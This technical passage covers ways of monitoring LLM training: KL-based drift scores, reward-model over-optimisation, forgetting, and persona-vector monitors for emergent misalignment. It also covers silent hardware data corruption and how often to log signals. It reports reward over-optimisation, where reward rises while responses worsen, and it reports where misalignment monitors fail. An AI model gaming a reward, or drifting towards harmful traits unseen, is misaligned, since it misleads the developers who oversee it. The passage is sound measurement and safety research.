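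A mismatch threshold would probably not carry over between models. In an ordinary GRPO run on the 30B model, mismatch grew by 88%, from 0.0142 to 0.0266. In a dense 7B model (one without separate experts), it grew by only 2% over the same number of updates, from 0.0106 to 0.0108. The dense model was also trained on different data, so its design may not explain the whole difference.

Other work differs on which signal comes first. On LongCat-Next, the number of responses with an extreme token rose along with the entropy and the gradient norm, but this correlation doesn't show which rose first. *Beyond Precision* proposes a surge in average response length as the early warning. Length is very easy to log, but responses may also grow longer because a model is learning to reason in more steps. In the Clip-Cov failure, length reached its limit at about the time accuracy collapsed, which would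 have been too late for a warning.

A log labeled "KL" can also mislead. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and a flat curve is evidence about mismatch only if those distributions come from the training engine and the inference engine. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* includes a GRPO run in which the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps while two common estimates of KL divergence stayed nearly flat. Both estimates used the training engine's probabilities to compare the model before and after an update, so they largely missed the mismatch with the inference engine.

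### Model collapse

In RL, rewards determine which of the model's own responses are reinforced. Even without this selection, training on generated text can reduce diversity through sampling alone. Suppose a model reproduces the frequencies in its training text exactly, and its successor learns only from 1,000 passages the model writes. A fact that appears in one in 1,000 passages on average will be missing from that sample 37% of the time. If it is missing, the successor never writes it, and neither does any model trained on the successor's text. This loss of rare material over repeated generations is called model collapse.

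Real language models don't copy frequencies so exactly, and larger samples slow the loss of material. Keeping the original text in every generation's training data also lets later models relearn what earlier ones lost. The danger is therefore greatest when generated text replaces human writing instead of adding to it. About 10 trillion tokens of the pretraining data for *K2-Horizon* were synthetic, mixed with web text and other sources, and the K2 Team reports scores competitive with those of other strong open models. A model can therefore train on large amounts of synthetic text and still perform well, but this was not a test of many generations trained on one another's output.

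Training loss could improve during model collapse, because less varied text is easier to predict. Loss on held-out human writing, measured separately for rare subjects, would be a better test.

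## Drift scores

A drift score measures how far a model, or the data it receives, has moved from a fixed reference. The reference is often the model before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is meant to change the model, so a drift score is useful only if the size or direction of the change helps reveal damage.

### Four kinds of drift

| Kind of drift | What the software compares | Text it needs |
|---|---|---|
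| Input | Two collections of data, such as last month's training text and this month's | The collections themselves |
| Output | Two models' probabilities for the next token | The same prompts for both models |
| Activation | The values that the same layer passes on in two models | The same text for both models |
| Weight | The weights of two checkpoints | None |

One of these distances can be large while another is small. If the training mixture shifts from code towards web text, the input has drifted before the model changes. Weights can also drift a long way without changing the outputs, for example when the weights before a normalisation layer double and the layer cancels the change in scale.

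Weight drift also depends on the number format. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that RL seemed to leave many weights unchanged, but only because bfloat16 rounded the smallest updates away. With 32-bit numbers, the models performed just as well, but no weights stayed unchanged.

### KL divergence

The usual measure of output drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same tokens, it is

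KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(k) log( P(k) / Q(k) )

The result is zero if P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. Each term counts in proportion to its probability under P, so the order matters. For P = (0.5, 0.5) and Q = (0.9, 0.1):

KL(P‖Q) = 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51 nats

KL(Q‖P) = 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37 nats

The difference between the two KL directions can be much larger for rare behaviour. Suppose the starting model gives a certain kind of answer 1% of the time, and fine-tuning cuts this to one in a million. KL(start‖new) is then 0.082 nats, while KL(new‖start) is only 0.010 nats. If fine-tuning instead raises a behaviour from one in a million to 1%, the two values swap. KL(start‖new) is therefore more sensitive to lost behaviour, and KL(new‖start) to new behaviour.

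### Estimating KL and choosing a reference

At a single position in a text, software can compute KL exactly by summing over the vocabulary. There are far too many possible whole responses to sum over, so the software estimates their KL by sampling responses y from P and averaging log P(y) − log Q(y).

Single samples are noisy and can be negative. In the example above, each sample from P gives either −0.59 or +1.61. The average of 100 samples has a standard error of 0.11, and reducing that to 0.01 takes about 12,000 samples.

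*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) reduces the noise by summing over the whole vocabulary at each position of a sampled response, instead of using only the sampled token. This estimate is unbiased, and its variance is never higher than that of the simple average.

Another method needs no generated text. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) approximates KL as half the variance of the difference between two models' log-probabilities on a fixed set of texts. The approximation works for models that are close together. It gives the same value in both directions, so it can't separate lost behaviour from new behaviour.

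*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) used the same approach to compare training checkpoints. Distances based on two different sets of texts had a correlation of 0.99, so the exact choice of texts may matter little for such comparisons. The research on forgetting shows that the choice can matter a great deal when all the prompts come from one task.

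The choice of reference can greatly change a drift score. For small changes, KL grows roughly with the square of the distance moved. If a model moves steadily in one direction, with a KL of 0.00001 between each checkpoint and the next, its KL from the start after 100 checkpoints is about 0.1, or 10,000 times as large. A log that compared each checkpoint only with the previous one would show a flat line. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) observed roughly this quadratic growth during RL in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

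Even in a signed log, a KL value means little unless the log also includes the reference model, the prompts and the order of the two models in the KL formula.

### Drift and reward over-optimisation

Many developers train a reward model to predict which of two responses people would prefer, then use RL to increase the reward. Because the reward model is imperfect, the reward can rise while the language model's responses get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied how this depends on the language model's KL divergence from the starting model.

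Because human ratings would have cost too much, the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights in place of people. They used its judgements on 100,000 pairs of responses to train and test smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights. They then optimised language models against a proxy and tracked the gold score, which rose and then fell.

They did this with RL and with best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n responses and the proxy picks one. With d = √KL(new‖start), these formulas fitted the gold score R:

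RL: R = d(α − β log d)

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

The constants α and β set how fast the gold score first rises and how soon over-optimisation cancels the gain. For best-of-n, the score peaks at d = α/(2β). With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, it peaks at a KL of 4 nats and returns to its starting level at 16 nats.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data with up to 1,000 responses (a KL of about 6 nats) and then tested it with up to 60,000 (about 10 nats). This makes the good fit more convincing than if they had chosen the formula after seeing all the data.

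But the experiment doesn't establish a safe level of KL for other models. The constants changed with the size of the proxy, and RL used far more KL than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimisation. Gao and colleagues also point out that some changes to a model raise KL without affecting either reward, while a very small, well-targeted change could substantially change its behaviour. Penalising KL during RL had much the same effect as stopping earlier, though they suspect this depends on the training settings.

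*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the RL formula also fits methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the original study varied the amount of preference data without finding an explicit law for how the constants depend on it.

### Drift and forgetting

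Training on a new task can damage old abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use. They trained dozens of versions with different settings and tested them on six unrelated benchmarks. RL did much less damage than supervised fine-tuning when both reached similar accuracy on the new task.

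To look for the cause, the researchers built a miniature version that they could run hundreds of times. A small network learned to classify pictures of digits and clothing. They then trained it only to tell odd digits from even ones, and tracked how much it forgot about clothing. For each drift score, they measured how much of the variation in forgetting a quadratic curve could explain (R², where 1 is a perfect fit):

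| Drift score | R² |
|---|---|
| Output: KL(start‖new) | 0.96 |
| Output: KL(new‖start) | 0.93 |
| Output: total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences) | 0.80 |
| Weights: spectral norm of the change | 0.58 |
| Activations: length of the change | 0.55 |
| Weights: sum of the absolute changes | 0.34 |

The output scores used only data from the new task, digits, but KL divergence predicted almost perfectly how much the model forgot about the old task, clothing. If this held in general, a developer could monitor forgetting without keeping any old data.

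A further experiment suggests that the distance matters more than the training method. The odd-or-even task has many correct labellings, because any even digit is a valid answer for an even digit. The researchers picked the correct labels closest to the starting model's predictions. Supervised training on these labels caused even less forgetting than RL.

The fit was weaker for the language models, with an R² of 0.71. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) reports a weaker relation still, a correlation of 0.52 between KL and forgetting across several models, methods and tasks, or an R² of about 0.27 for a straight line. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights lost 14.0 percentage points on other tasks after one kind of supervised fine-tuning on general knowledge, at a KL of 3.0, but only 0.9 points after RL on arithmetic puzzles, at a KL of 34.9.

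Pooling the tasks probably weakens the correlation, because every method produced a much higher KL on the arithmetic puzzles. The researchers also estimated KL from only 100 examples. But even on a single task, the version with the higher KL didn't always forget more. On general knowledge, the same Qwen model had a KL of 9.2 and lost 11.9 points after a second kind of supervised fine-tuning.

The choice of prompts may explain some of the exceptions. Luo, Wang and colleagues (*RL Forgets!*, 2026) found that RL also caused serious forgetting when they trained image-and-text models on five tasks in succession. Penalising KL on prompts from the current task didn't prevent the forgetting and made the new tasks harder to learn. They argue that KL on new prompts predicts forgetting well only when the old and new tasks are similar.

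For KL on old prompts, Luo and colleagues prove a limit on the damage:

loss of average reward ≤ B · √(H · KL / 2)

B is the range of possible rewards and H is the maximum length of a response in tokens. KL is the average KL(old‖new) per token, measured on the old model's responses to old prompts. With rewards between 0 and 1 and responses of up to 1,000 tokens, a KL of 0.00002 nats per token guarantees that the success rate falls by no more than 10 percentage points. At 0.002 nats per token, the limit is 100 points, which doesn't rule out any drop. A very low KL on old prompts is strong evidence that the model has kept its abilities on those tasks, but a higher KL doesn't show that it has lost them.

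*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) likewise measures KL on tasks that the model is meant to retain.

Limiting drift during training gives mixed results. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), fine-tuning on invented news cut a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on hard mathematics problems from 37% to 24%. With a penalty on drift, measured by KL divergence, the score fell only to 36%. The score of a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family fell from 50% to 24% without the penalty and to 28% with it.

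### Persona vectors

The distances described so far measure the size of a change but not its kind. Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, measure movement towards a chosen character trait. According to *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026), their work automated the construction of these vectors and linked shifts in activations to changes in behaviour caused by training.

To build a direction for malice, for example, researchers instruct the model to be malicious in one set of conversations and benevolent in another. They average the activations of one layer over each set and subtract:

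v = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without it

To measure drift, they average the same layer's activations h over a fixed set of prompts and compute how far h extends along v:

s = h·v / ‖v‖

The drift is the change in s since the start of training. Suppose a toy layer has two values and v points along the first. If h moves from (1, 1) to (1.5, 4), the total distance is about 3.0, but the movement along v is only 0.5.

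*Where is the Mind?* (2026) explains why such movement could affect behaviour well beyond the training data. Fine-tuning can add a nearly constant vector to the activations. If this vector points along an existing trait direction, the trait becomes stronger in unrelated conversations too. In experiments, artificially adding such a direction produced misbehaviour and subtracting it suppressed the misbehaviour, which supports a causal role.

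Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) compared directed and undirected drift in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. Emergent misalignment is harmful behaviour that spreads beyond the narrow topic of the training data. They fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion weights and measured activation drift every 10 steps on 115 neutral prompts. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its scored answers to separate test questions were misaligned.

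For each measurement, the researchers fitted a rule on four datasets and tested it on 468 checkpoints from three other datasets. Their own method used seven directions, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking.

| Measurement | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One persona vector, for "evil" | 3.7% | 25.5% |
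| Length of the activation change | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Size of the weight change | 50.2% | 16.7% |

For the single persona vector, the likelihood ratio is 0.963/0.255, or about 3.8, for an alarm and about 0.05 for no alarm. In these runs, a low score was therefore strong evidence that a checkpoint was safe, but a high score was only modest evidence that it was dangerous. The checkpoints came from only 36 runs, though, and the 95% confidence interval for the share of safe checkpoints that were flagged is 12% to 42%.

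A direction built to detect malice may not detect that a model has become careless or flattering, and the standard procedure for finding directions fails for some traits. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that researchers could borrow a direction for such a trait from a related fine-tuned model, but it does not establish whether directions still work after further fine-tuning. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) is more encouraging, because it found that directions from early in pretraining still influenced the same traits in the finished model, although they kept changing during training.

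The rules that turn drift into an alarm transfer less well. When Nghiem and colleagues applied their best rule to a 14-billion-weight Qwen model without refitting it, the rule missed every dangerous checkpoint. Refitting it on that model's own data cut the miss rate to 16%. The method also failed when the starting model was already misaligned, even after refitting, so low drift is reassuring only if the starting model was sound.

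### Large harmless drift and small harmful drift

Nghiem and colleagues also measured how much drift harmless training can cause. They fine-tuned the same models on identical prompts about extreme sports, with either dangerous or sensible answers. The sensible answers caused 72% as much drift along the seven directions as the dangerous ones in the Llama model, and 65% as much in the smaller Qwen model. Yet across all four models, fewer than 0.5% of responses were misaligned after training on sensible answers, compared with 7% to 26% after training on dangerous ones.

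Very low drift can be a fault too. If a model's outputs on a new task are the same after fine-tuning as before, it has learned nothing from the training.

A mean KL can hide a serious change, just as a mean loss can. If KL rises by 5 nats on one prompt in 10,000 and stays the same on the rest, the mean rises by only 0.0005 nats. A random sample of 1,000 prompts would miss the affected kind about 90% of the time. Logging the largest KL alongside the mean helps only if the sample includes such a prompt, so developers who know which abilities or safeguards matter most need to separately test prompts that exercise them.

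## Detecting hardware that computes wrong results

Every measurement described so far depends on the chips computing correctly. In silent data corruption, a chip produces a wrong result without raising an error, and training continues with the wrong numbers.

### How a wrong number arises and spreads

Error-correcting codes protect a GPU's memory by storing extra bits, so that the hardware can repair one flipped bit or detect two, but they don't cover the arithmetic. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang et al., 2026) examines 23 GPUs at ByteDance that had computed wrong results. Tests before deployment found only 25% of the company's confirmed cases, and 40% appeared around a year after deployment. The vendor's analysis suggests that heavy use wears the circuits, gradually changing their electrical resistance.

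The faults were hard to trigger. One GPU got 32-bit matrix products wrong only when the inputs lay in certain ranges. Temperatures, clock speeds and memory-error counts looked the same as on healthy GPUs.

The harm depends partly on which bit is wrong. If a derivative stored in bfloat16 should be 0.001, a wrong bit in the fraction changes it by at most about 50%. A wrong bit in the exponent can change it to 0.256, or to about 3 × 10³⁵ if the exponent's highest bit is wrong.

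In large runs, many workers hold copies of the same weights. Each computes a gradient on its own part of the batch, and every worker applies the average to its copy. If 47 workers return 0.001 and one returns 0.256, the average is 0.0063, about six times the correct value.

With the larger error, the average is still finite, but its square is too big for a 32-bit format, so the gradient norm becomes infinite. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) point out in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* that the clipping factor c/‖g‖ then becomes zero. This zeroes every worker's gradient for that step, and the optimiser moves the weights using only its average of past gradients.

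### Faulty machines compared with sound ones

The most direct evidence on training comes from real defective machines. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Jeffrey Ma and colleagues at Harvard and Amazon paired each of 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests with a sound machine running the same training. A compiler fixed the order of all operations, so sound machines produced identical results, bit for bit, and any difference was due to a fault.

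Errors build on one another, so the researchers also measured them in isolation. In one experiment, they overwrote the faulty machine's results with the correct ones after each part of a layer. In another, they overwrote its weights with the correct ones after each training step.

Wrong values were usually rare, but they were sometimes far from correct. On the worst machine, 2.9% of the attention layers' output values in the forward pass were wrong, while on 13 of the 15 machines the share was below one in 60,000. At one machine's worst point, its wrong values were off by an average of more than 100 times the correct value.

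The largest error in the whole gradient was 5.1% of the true gradient's length, so it could change the gradient norm by at most 5.1%. A monitor that flags jumps of several times the usual norm would miss a change that small.

The researchers then let the errors accumulate while pretraining a model with about 8 billion weights for 2,500 steps. In this test, mentioned earlier, the weights drifted but the loss stayed normal on all 15 faulty machines, so a normal loss curve had a likelihood ratio of about 1.

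The weights drifted at similar rates on most machines, even though some made errors far more often than others. One machine made no errors until step 450, and then its weights quickly drifted too. Ma and colleagues conclude that an error mainly starts the drift and that training itself enlarges it.

Faulty hardware can change a model's weights without making the model less accurate. When the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model on question-answering tasks, most faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the sound machine's. These models' answers differed from the sound model's no more than those of a model trained on the same data in a different order. But on one task, the loss spiked on some faulty machines. One spike came near the end of training and left the model with 0% accuracy, compared with 91% on the sound machine.

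A follow-up, *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics* (Pei, Lausen and Karypis, 2025), helps explain why the loss reacts only sometimes. The researchers trained models on 12 faulty machines. With stable settings, the final loss was at most 0.17% higher than on a sound machine. When they destabilised training by making the optimiser's average of squared gradients adapt much more slowly, the final loss was more than 0.5% higher on six machines, and 3.1% higher on the worst of them. At ten times the original learning rate, training on one machine diverged despite gradient clipping.

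A hardware fault is most likely to show up in the loss when training is already unstable. But the loss of an unstable run can also spike on sound hardware, so a spike is hard to interpret.

### Incident counts

Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3 training to silent data corruption, or about one every nine days. According to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), these made up 1.4% of the unexpected interruptions. Google estimated one such event every week or two while training its Gemini models.

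More recently, Zheng and colleagues reported 40 defective GPUs found in production at ByteDance. They don't give the number of GPUs in use, so the fault rate can't be calculated. ZenML's *LLMOps database*, a third-party collection of case studies, attributes a figure of about one fault per thousand devices to Meta. At that rate, a cluster of 16,000 GPUs would contain about 16 faulty ones, though the summary gives no time period.

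All these counts cover only the faults that someone noticed.

### Comparing copies of the weights

Workers that start with the same weights and apply the same average gradient should still have weights that match to the last bit after each update. A checksum, a short number computed from all the weights, makes this easy to test. If one worker's checksum differs from the others, something has gone wrong on that worker. The same test works on copies of the optimiser's state.

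The check adds little overhead, because each worker only reads its weights once and exchanges a short number. It catches a worker that applies the update incorrectly or whose stored weights change. But as Altenbernd and colleagues note, it doesn't address errors in the forward or backward pass that spread through the averaging. In the example above, all 48 workers apply the wrong value of 0.0063, so their checksums still match.

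Many large runs also divide the optimiser's work, so each worker updates one part of the weights and sends the result to the other workers. A wrong update then reaches every copy too, and the checksums still match.

### Repeating a computation

Running the same work on a second machine can catch errors in any operation, including the forward and backward passes. This check requires deterministic training, in which the same inputs always give the same bits. ByteDance's engineers achieved this by fixing random seeds, the choice of GPU programs and the order of additions between machines. They report that doing so changed the time per step by less than 0.01%.

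Repeating everything would roughly double the computation. Ma and colleagues suggest one extra worker that recomputes a different worker's gradient at each step. With 48 workers, this adds about 2% to the hardware, but it checks each worker only once every 48 steps. If a defective worker makes an error on 1% of its steps, the extra worker will take 4,800 steps on average to catch an error. At OPEN-1B's 28 seconds a step, that is about 37 hours.

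ByteDance instead repeats work after a suspicious event such as a loss spike or an unexplained crash. Its system, SDCHunter, returns to the last checkpoint and splits the workers into two halves that process the same data. It then compares checksums of the values passed between groups of layers. If the checksums differ, a third run on spare machines can show which half is wrong. The replay takes fewer than 100 steps, each less than 4% slower than normal.

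Locating the exact faulty operation takes more detailed checks, and checksums after every GPU operation made training take almost eight times as long. Heavy monitoring also lowered the error rate on two defective GPUs, apparently because it changed the timing of their work. An exact replay can miss a rare fault, because while some GPUs failed in every replay, others failed in as few as one in 100 million.

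Repeating only suspicious steps, on the same machine, takes less computation. Altenbernd and colleagues flag a step when the size of the weight update changes suddenly, counting the change more heavily if the gradient norm also jumps. Injecting faults while training a model with 60 million weights raised its final loss from 3.50 to 3.61. Repeating the flagged steps kept it at 3.50. The method added about 1% to the running time and raised no false alarms in runs without faults.

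That test favoured the method, because the researchers chose faults with strong effects and switched them off during the repeat. A permanently damaged circuit might give the same wrong answer twice. When *TrainSDC* tested the method on a Llama model with 10 corrupted values per fault, the method removed only about 37% of the rise in final loss and added 12% to the running time.

*TrainSDC* always computes the queries and keys of the attention layers twice and compares the results. Together with two other protections, this kept the final loss almost unchanged and increased running time by 1.7% to 6.8%. But with 10 corrupted values per fault, the repeated computation alone barely helped the Llama model. Most of the benefit came from multiplying the gradients by 2¹⁵ during the backward pass and dividing them afterward, which limits the damage from a fault but does not detect it. Larger numbers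 have more exponent bits already set to 1, so a flipped bit is more likely to shrink the number than to enlarge it.

### Checking matrix products

Most of the arithmetic in training consists of matrix products, and an algebraic identity can check them without repeating them. If C = AB and w is a column of ones, then

Cw = A(Bw)

The left side adds up each row of C. The right side gets the same sums by a different route. Take a small example:

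A = (1 2; 3 4), B = (5 6; 7 8), C = (19 22; 43 50)

The rows of C add up to 41 and 93. The rows of B add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying A by these sums also gives 41 and 93. If a chip returned 54 instead of 50, the second row of C would add up to 97, and the check would fail.

For matrices of size 4,096, the check needs about 4,096 times fewer multiplications than the product, but in practice it adds much more running time than this ratio suggests. *V-ABFT* (2026) reports an average slowdown of 12% on Ascend processors.

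The main difficulty is rounding, which makes the two sides differ slightly even on a sound chip, so the check needs a tolerance. Ma and colleagues set the tolerance with a standard formula that is reliable only if the matrix size times the rounding error of the number format stays below 0.01. For a matrix of size 4,096, this value is about 0.0005 in 32-bit arithmetic but about 32 in bfloat16. Their check raised false alarms on sound machines when they tried it in bfloat16. *V-ABFT* sets tighter tolerances by modelling the difference between the two sides directly.

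In 32-bit arithmetic, the check flagged errors frequently on only one of Ma and colleagues' 15 faulty machines. The errors may have been too small to exceed the tolerance, the extra work may have made them rarer, or they may have occurred outside the matrix products. ByteDance's data make the last explanation plausible, since an ordinary matrix product was the first operation to go wrong on only 17% of the GPUs studied. On the four GPUs with such errors, the 16-bit matrix units still worked correctly, so the faults that Altenbernd and colleagues injected into 16-bit products may be a poor model of natural ones.

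### Software faults with a normal loss

Comparing machines doesn't help if they all run the same faulty code, because they will all produce the same wrong answer. Wen and colleagues' count of silent software problems showed that monitoring the loss is a poor substitute.

TrainCheck, which Jiang and colleagues presented in 2025, records function calls and variable values in training runs known to be good, and infers rules that always held. A rule might be that a weight shared by two GPUs has the same value on both. TrainCheck then checks whether a new run breaks any of these rules. According to *torchtest2* (2026), it detected 18 of 20 real silent errors within one training iteration.

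Such a rule might have caught SmolLM3's bug at the first step, if the tool had learned from a correct run that the two halves of a split model start with different weights. But if the runs it learned from had contained the same bug, the tool would have treated it as normal. A detection rate of 90% on 20 known errors doesn't measure how often the tool raises false alarms on legitimate changes to the code.

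Some faults arise below the code that developers write, for example in the compiler, which translates a model's code into programs for the GPU. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026) argues that researchers have paid too little attention to compilers. One way to look for errors that the compiler introduces is to run a small batch with and without it and compare the results, again allowing for small differences from rounding.

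### Which faults need a direct check

Loss and gradient norm show large errors in the backward pass most clearly. When Altenbernd and colleagues flipped exponent bits in the backward pass, the gradient norm sometimes rose from about 2 to between 100 and 10¹⁹. Faults in the forward pass caused no such jumps, and flipped sign or fraction bits had no measurable effect on the final loss. Yet the weights differed from those of a fault-free run in every case the researchers compared.

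*TrainSDC* reports that, within the forward pass, lasting damage came mainly from errors in queries and keys, which changed the loss only modestly at first. Errors in several other parts caused larger jumps in the loss that faded. A direct check is therefore most valuable for queries and keys, because errors there are hard to detect early from the loss.

Zheng and colleagues measured how often different methods detect faults, both on ByteDance's confirmed defective GPUs and with artificial errors:

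| Method | Defective GPUs found | Injected faults found | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 25% (loss or gradient norm) | 16% | 127 steps |
| Gradient norm | 25% (loss or gradient norm) | 17% | 109 steps |
| Limits on the optimiser's running averages | 50% | 33% | 25 steps |
| SDCHunter | 100% | 91% | 3 steps |

Standard hardware tests found only 20% to 37.5% of the defective GPUs. Meta (2025) reports that its Hardware Sentinel, which looks for anomalies without running special tests, outperforms test-based methods by 41% across the company's data centres. On ByteDance's GPUs, Hardware Sentinel found 17.5% of the defective ones.

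SDCHunter's 100% is weaker evidence than it appears, because it counts only GPUs confirmed as faulty, and ByteDance used SDCHunter to help confirm them. The total also leaves out faulty GPUs that never caused a visible problem, so the loss or gradient norm probably reveals less than 25% of all faulty GPUs.

Even if 25% of defective GPUs caused an alarm, a log with no alarms would be weak evidence that the hardware is sound. If sound hardware never caused an alarm, the likelihood ratio would be 0.75, and a log with no alarms would lower a 10% chance of a defective GPU only to about 7.7%.

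## How often to sample, and how accurate the alarms are

The software can detect a fault only if it measures a signal while the fault is affecting that signal. Measuring more often catches more faults but takes more computing time and creates more chances for a false alarm.

### The chance of seeing an event

Suppose that the software logs one value every k steps and that an event lasts d steps, where d is at most k. Relative to the logging schedule, the event can start in k different positions. If its timing has nothing to do with the schedule, all k are equally likely, and d of them put a logged step inside the event. The chance that the log shows the event is therefore

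P(seen) = d/k

A 20-step loss spike has a 20/500, or 4%, chance of appearing in a log that records one value every 500 steps. An event always appears in the log if it lasts at least as long as the interval between logged values.

| Length of the event | One value every 10 steps | Every 100 steps | Every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 4 steps | 40% | 4% | 0.8% |
| 20 steps | 100% | 20% | 4% |
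| 151 steps | 100% | 100% | 30% |

Many real spikes belong in the top two rows, including half of those in the first phase of the largest K2-Horizon model.

A sparse log without spikes is therefore weak evidence that none occurred. If a run had ten separate 20-step spikes, a log of every 500th step would have a 0.96¹⁰, or 66%, chance of missing them all. A run without spikes would always produce a clean log, so a clean log has a likelihood ratio of 0.66 for ten such spikes versus none.

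A sparse log of OPEN-1B's training would have missed most of its high gradient norms. Donaghy and colleagues recorded the norm at every step and found 343 values above the clipping limit of 1.0 in 80,957 steps. After the opening warmup, each rise above the limit lasted one step before the norm returned to normal. A log of every 500th step would contain fewer than one of the 343 values on average. Norms of 5.78 at step 1,782 and 6.88 at step 43,737 made the software skip ten updates in total, and a log of every hundredth step would contain neither norm.

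The formula fails if events recur on the same schedule as logging. For example, if the software logs and saves a checkpoint at every multiple of 500 steps, and a bug in the saving code disturbs the following step, the log would miss the disturbance every time. Logging one randomly chosen step from each interval avoids this problem.

### Point samples, means and maxima

Instead of one step's value, a log can hold the mean or the maximum of each interval. Take a loss that normally averages 2.100 with a standard deviation of 0.006, and an interval of 500 steps:

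| What the log holds | Normal interval | One step is 0.04 nats too high | 20 steps are 1 nat too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value at one step | About 2.100 | About 2.140, in 0.2% of cases | About 3.1, in 4% of cases |
| Mean | 2.1000 | 2.1001 | 2.1400 |
| Maximum | About 2.118 | About 2.140 | About 3.1 |

Averaging 500 independent values reduces the noise to about 0.0003 nats, so the mean easily reveals the 20-step spike but not the single high step. The maximum reveals both but not how long they lasted, which a count of the steps above some limit would show. For signals where low values are the danger, such as attention entropy, the log must include the minimum.

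Noise alone usually puts the largest of 500 ordinary loss values in an interval about three standard deviations above the average, so an alarm should compare each interval's maximum with earlier maxima, not with the average loss.

Means and maxima save storage but no computation, because the software still has to measure every step. And storage is rarely a problem. A million steps with 1,000 four-byte values each take up

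1,000,000 × 1,000 × 4 bytes = 4 GB

The weights of OPEN-1B alone take up 3.2 GB at two bytes each. A complete log of a thousand signals is therefore about as large as one small checkpoint, so there is little reason to thin out signals that the software computes anyway.

### Setting intervals by cost

If a measurement takes c seconds, a training step takes t seconds, and the software measures every k steps, the measurement lengthens training by a share of

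c / (k · t)

For OPEN-1B, computing a digest of the weights and optimiser state took about 6 seconds, and the rest of a training step took about 22. Donaghy and colleagues computed a digest at every step so that others could check each step, and this made training about 28% longer. Computing one every 100 steps would have added about 0.3%.

The formula also gives the shortest interval that keeps the added training time within a chosen limit. If each step takes 28 seconds, running a ten-minute benchmark test about every 2,100 steps adds 1% to the training time. By contrast, Kumar and colleagues found that keeping a running average of the gradient norm and comparing every step with it had a negligible effect on training speed.

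These costs suggest the following intervals:

| Signals | Extra work | Reasonable interval |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, global and per-layer gradient norms, count of invalid numbers | Almost none | Every step |
| Output entropy, response length, training–inference mismatch | Little, if the software already has the probabilities | Every batch |
| Size of the weights, attention entropy on a small fixed batch | One pass over the weights or a short extra run | Every 50 to 200 steps |
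| Spectra of updates, drift on fixed prompts | Seconds to minutes | Every few hundred steps |
| Held-out loss, benchmarks | Minutes to hours | Every 500 to several thousand steps |

The sampling interval also has to be shorter than the advance warning the signal can give. An interval of 500 steps suits the spectra of updates, which in one experiment changed about 4,000 steps before the loss did. The same interval would make the gradient norm useless for warning of spikes, because on the largest K2-Horizon model it gave a clear signal only in the last ten steps before a spike.

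The dashboard in *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) combines cheap and expensive signals on one schedule. The AI Training Platform Team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute used it while adapting DeepSeek-V4 models to operations research, the mathematics of problems such as scheduling and transport. Every 500 steps, it logs two groups of measurements:

- Training health: the loss, the gradient norm, the number of invalid values, and the share of the hardware's peak speed in use.
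- Retained abilities: prediction error on operations-research text and on a fixed collection of Wikipedia and books, scores on small parts of two benchmarks, and the quality of the model's code on 200 Python problems.

Engineers read the dashboard and decide what to do, so no alarm stops the run automatically. If code quality declines steadily, for example, they might pause training and inspect recent data.

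An interval of 500 steps makes sense for the tests of retained abilities, which take time to run and whose results usually change slowly. It makes less sense for the gradient norm. The team treats a spike as an immediate sign of trouble, but if each dashboard entry records the norm of a single step, the dashboard will show a one-step spike only 0.2% of the time. Invalid values are easier to catch because they usually stay in the weights once they get there, so the next entry will show them, though by then the run may have wasted up to 499 steps.

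Short runs also need shorter intervals. The team's fine-tuning set has about 10,000 examples. Three passes through it in batches of 64 would take about 470 steps, so logging every 500 steps would record nothing between the start and the end.

### A short event between checkpoints

Some important changes happen only once, such as the formation of induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue a repeated sequence. If a text contains A B C and later A B, the head attends to the earlier sequence, and the model predicts C. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that at early checkpoints the model relies on how common each token is, and the repetition doesn't improve its predictions.

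Olsson and colleagues found in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that induction heads formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, perhaps 1% to 2% of the way through training for a large model. In the same window, the models became much better at using earlier text, and the loss fell visibly faster than before or after.

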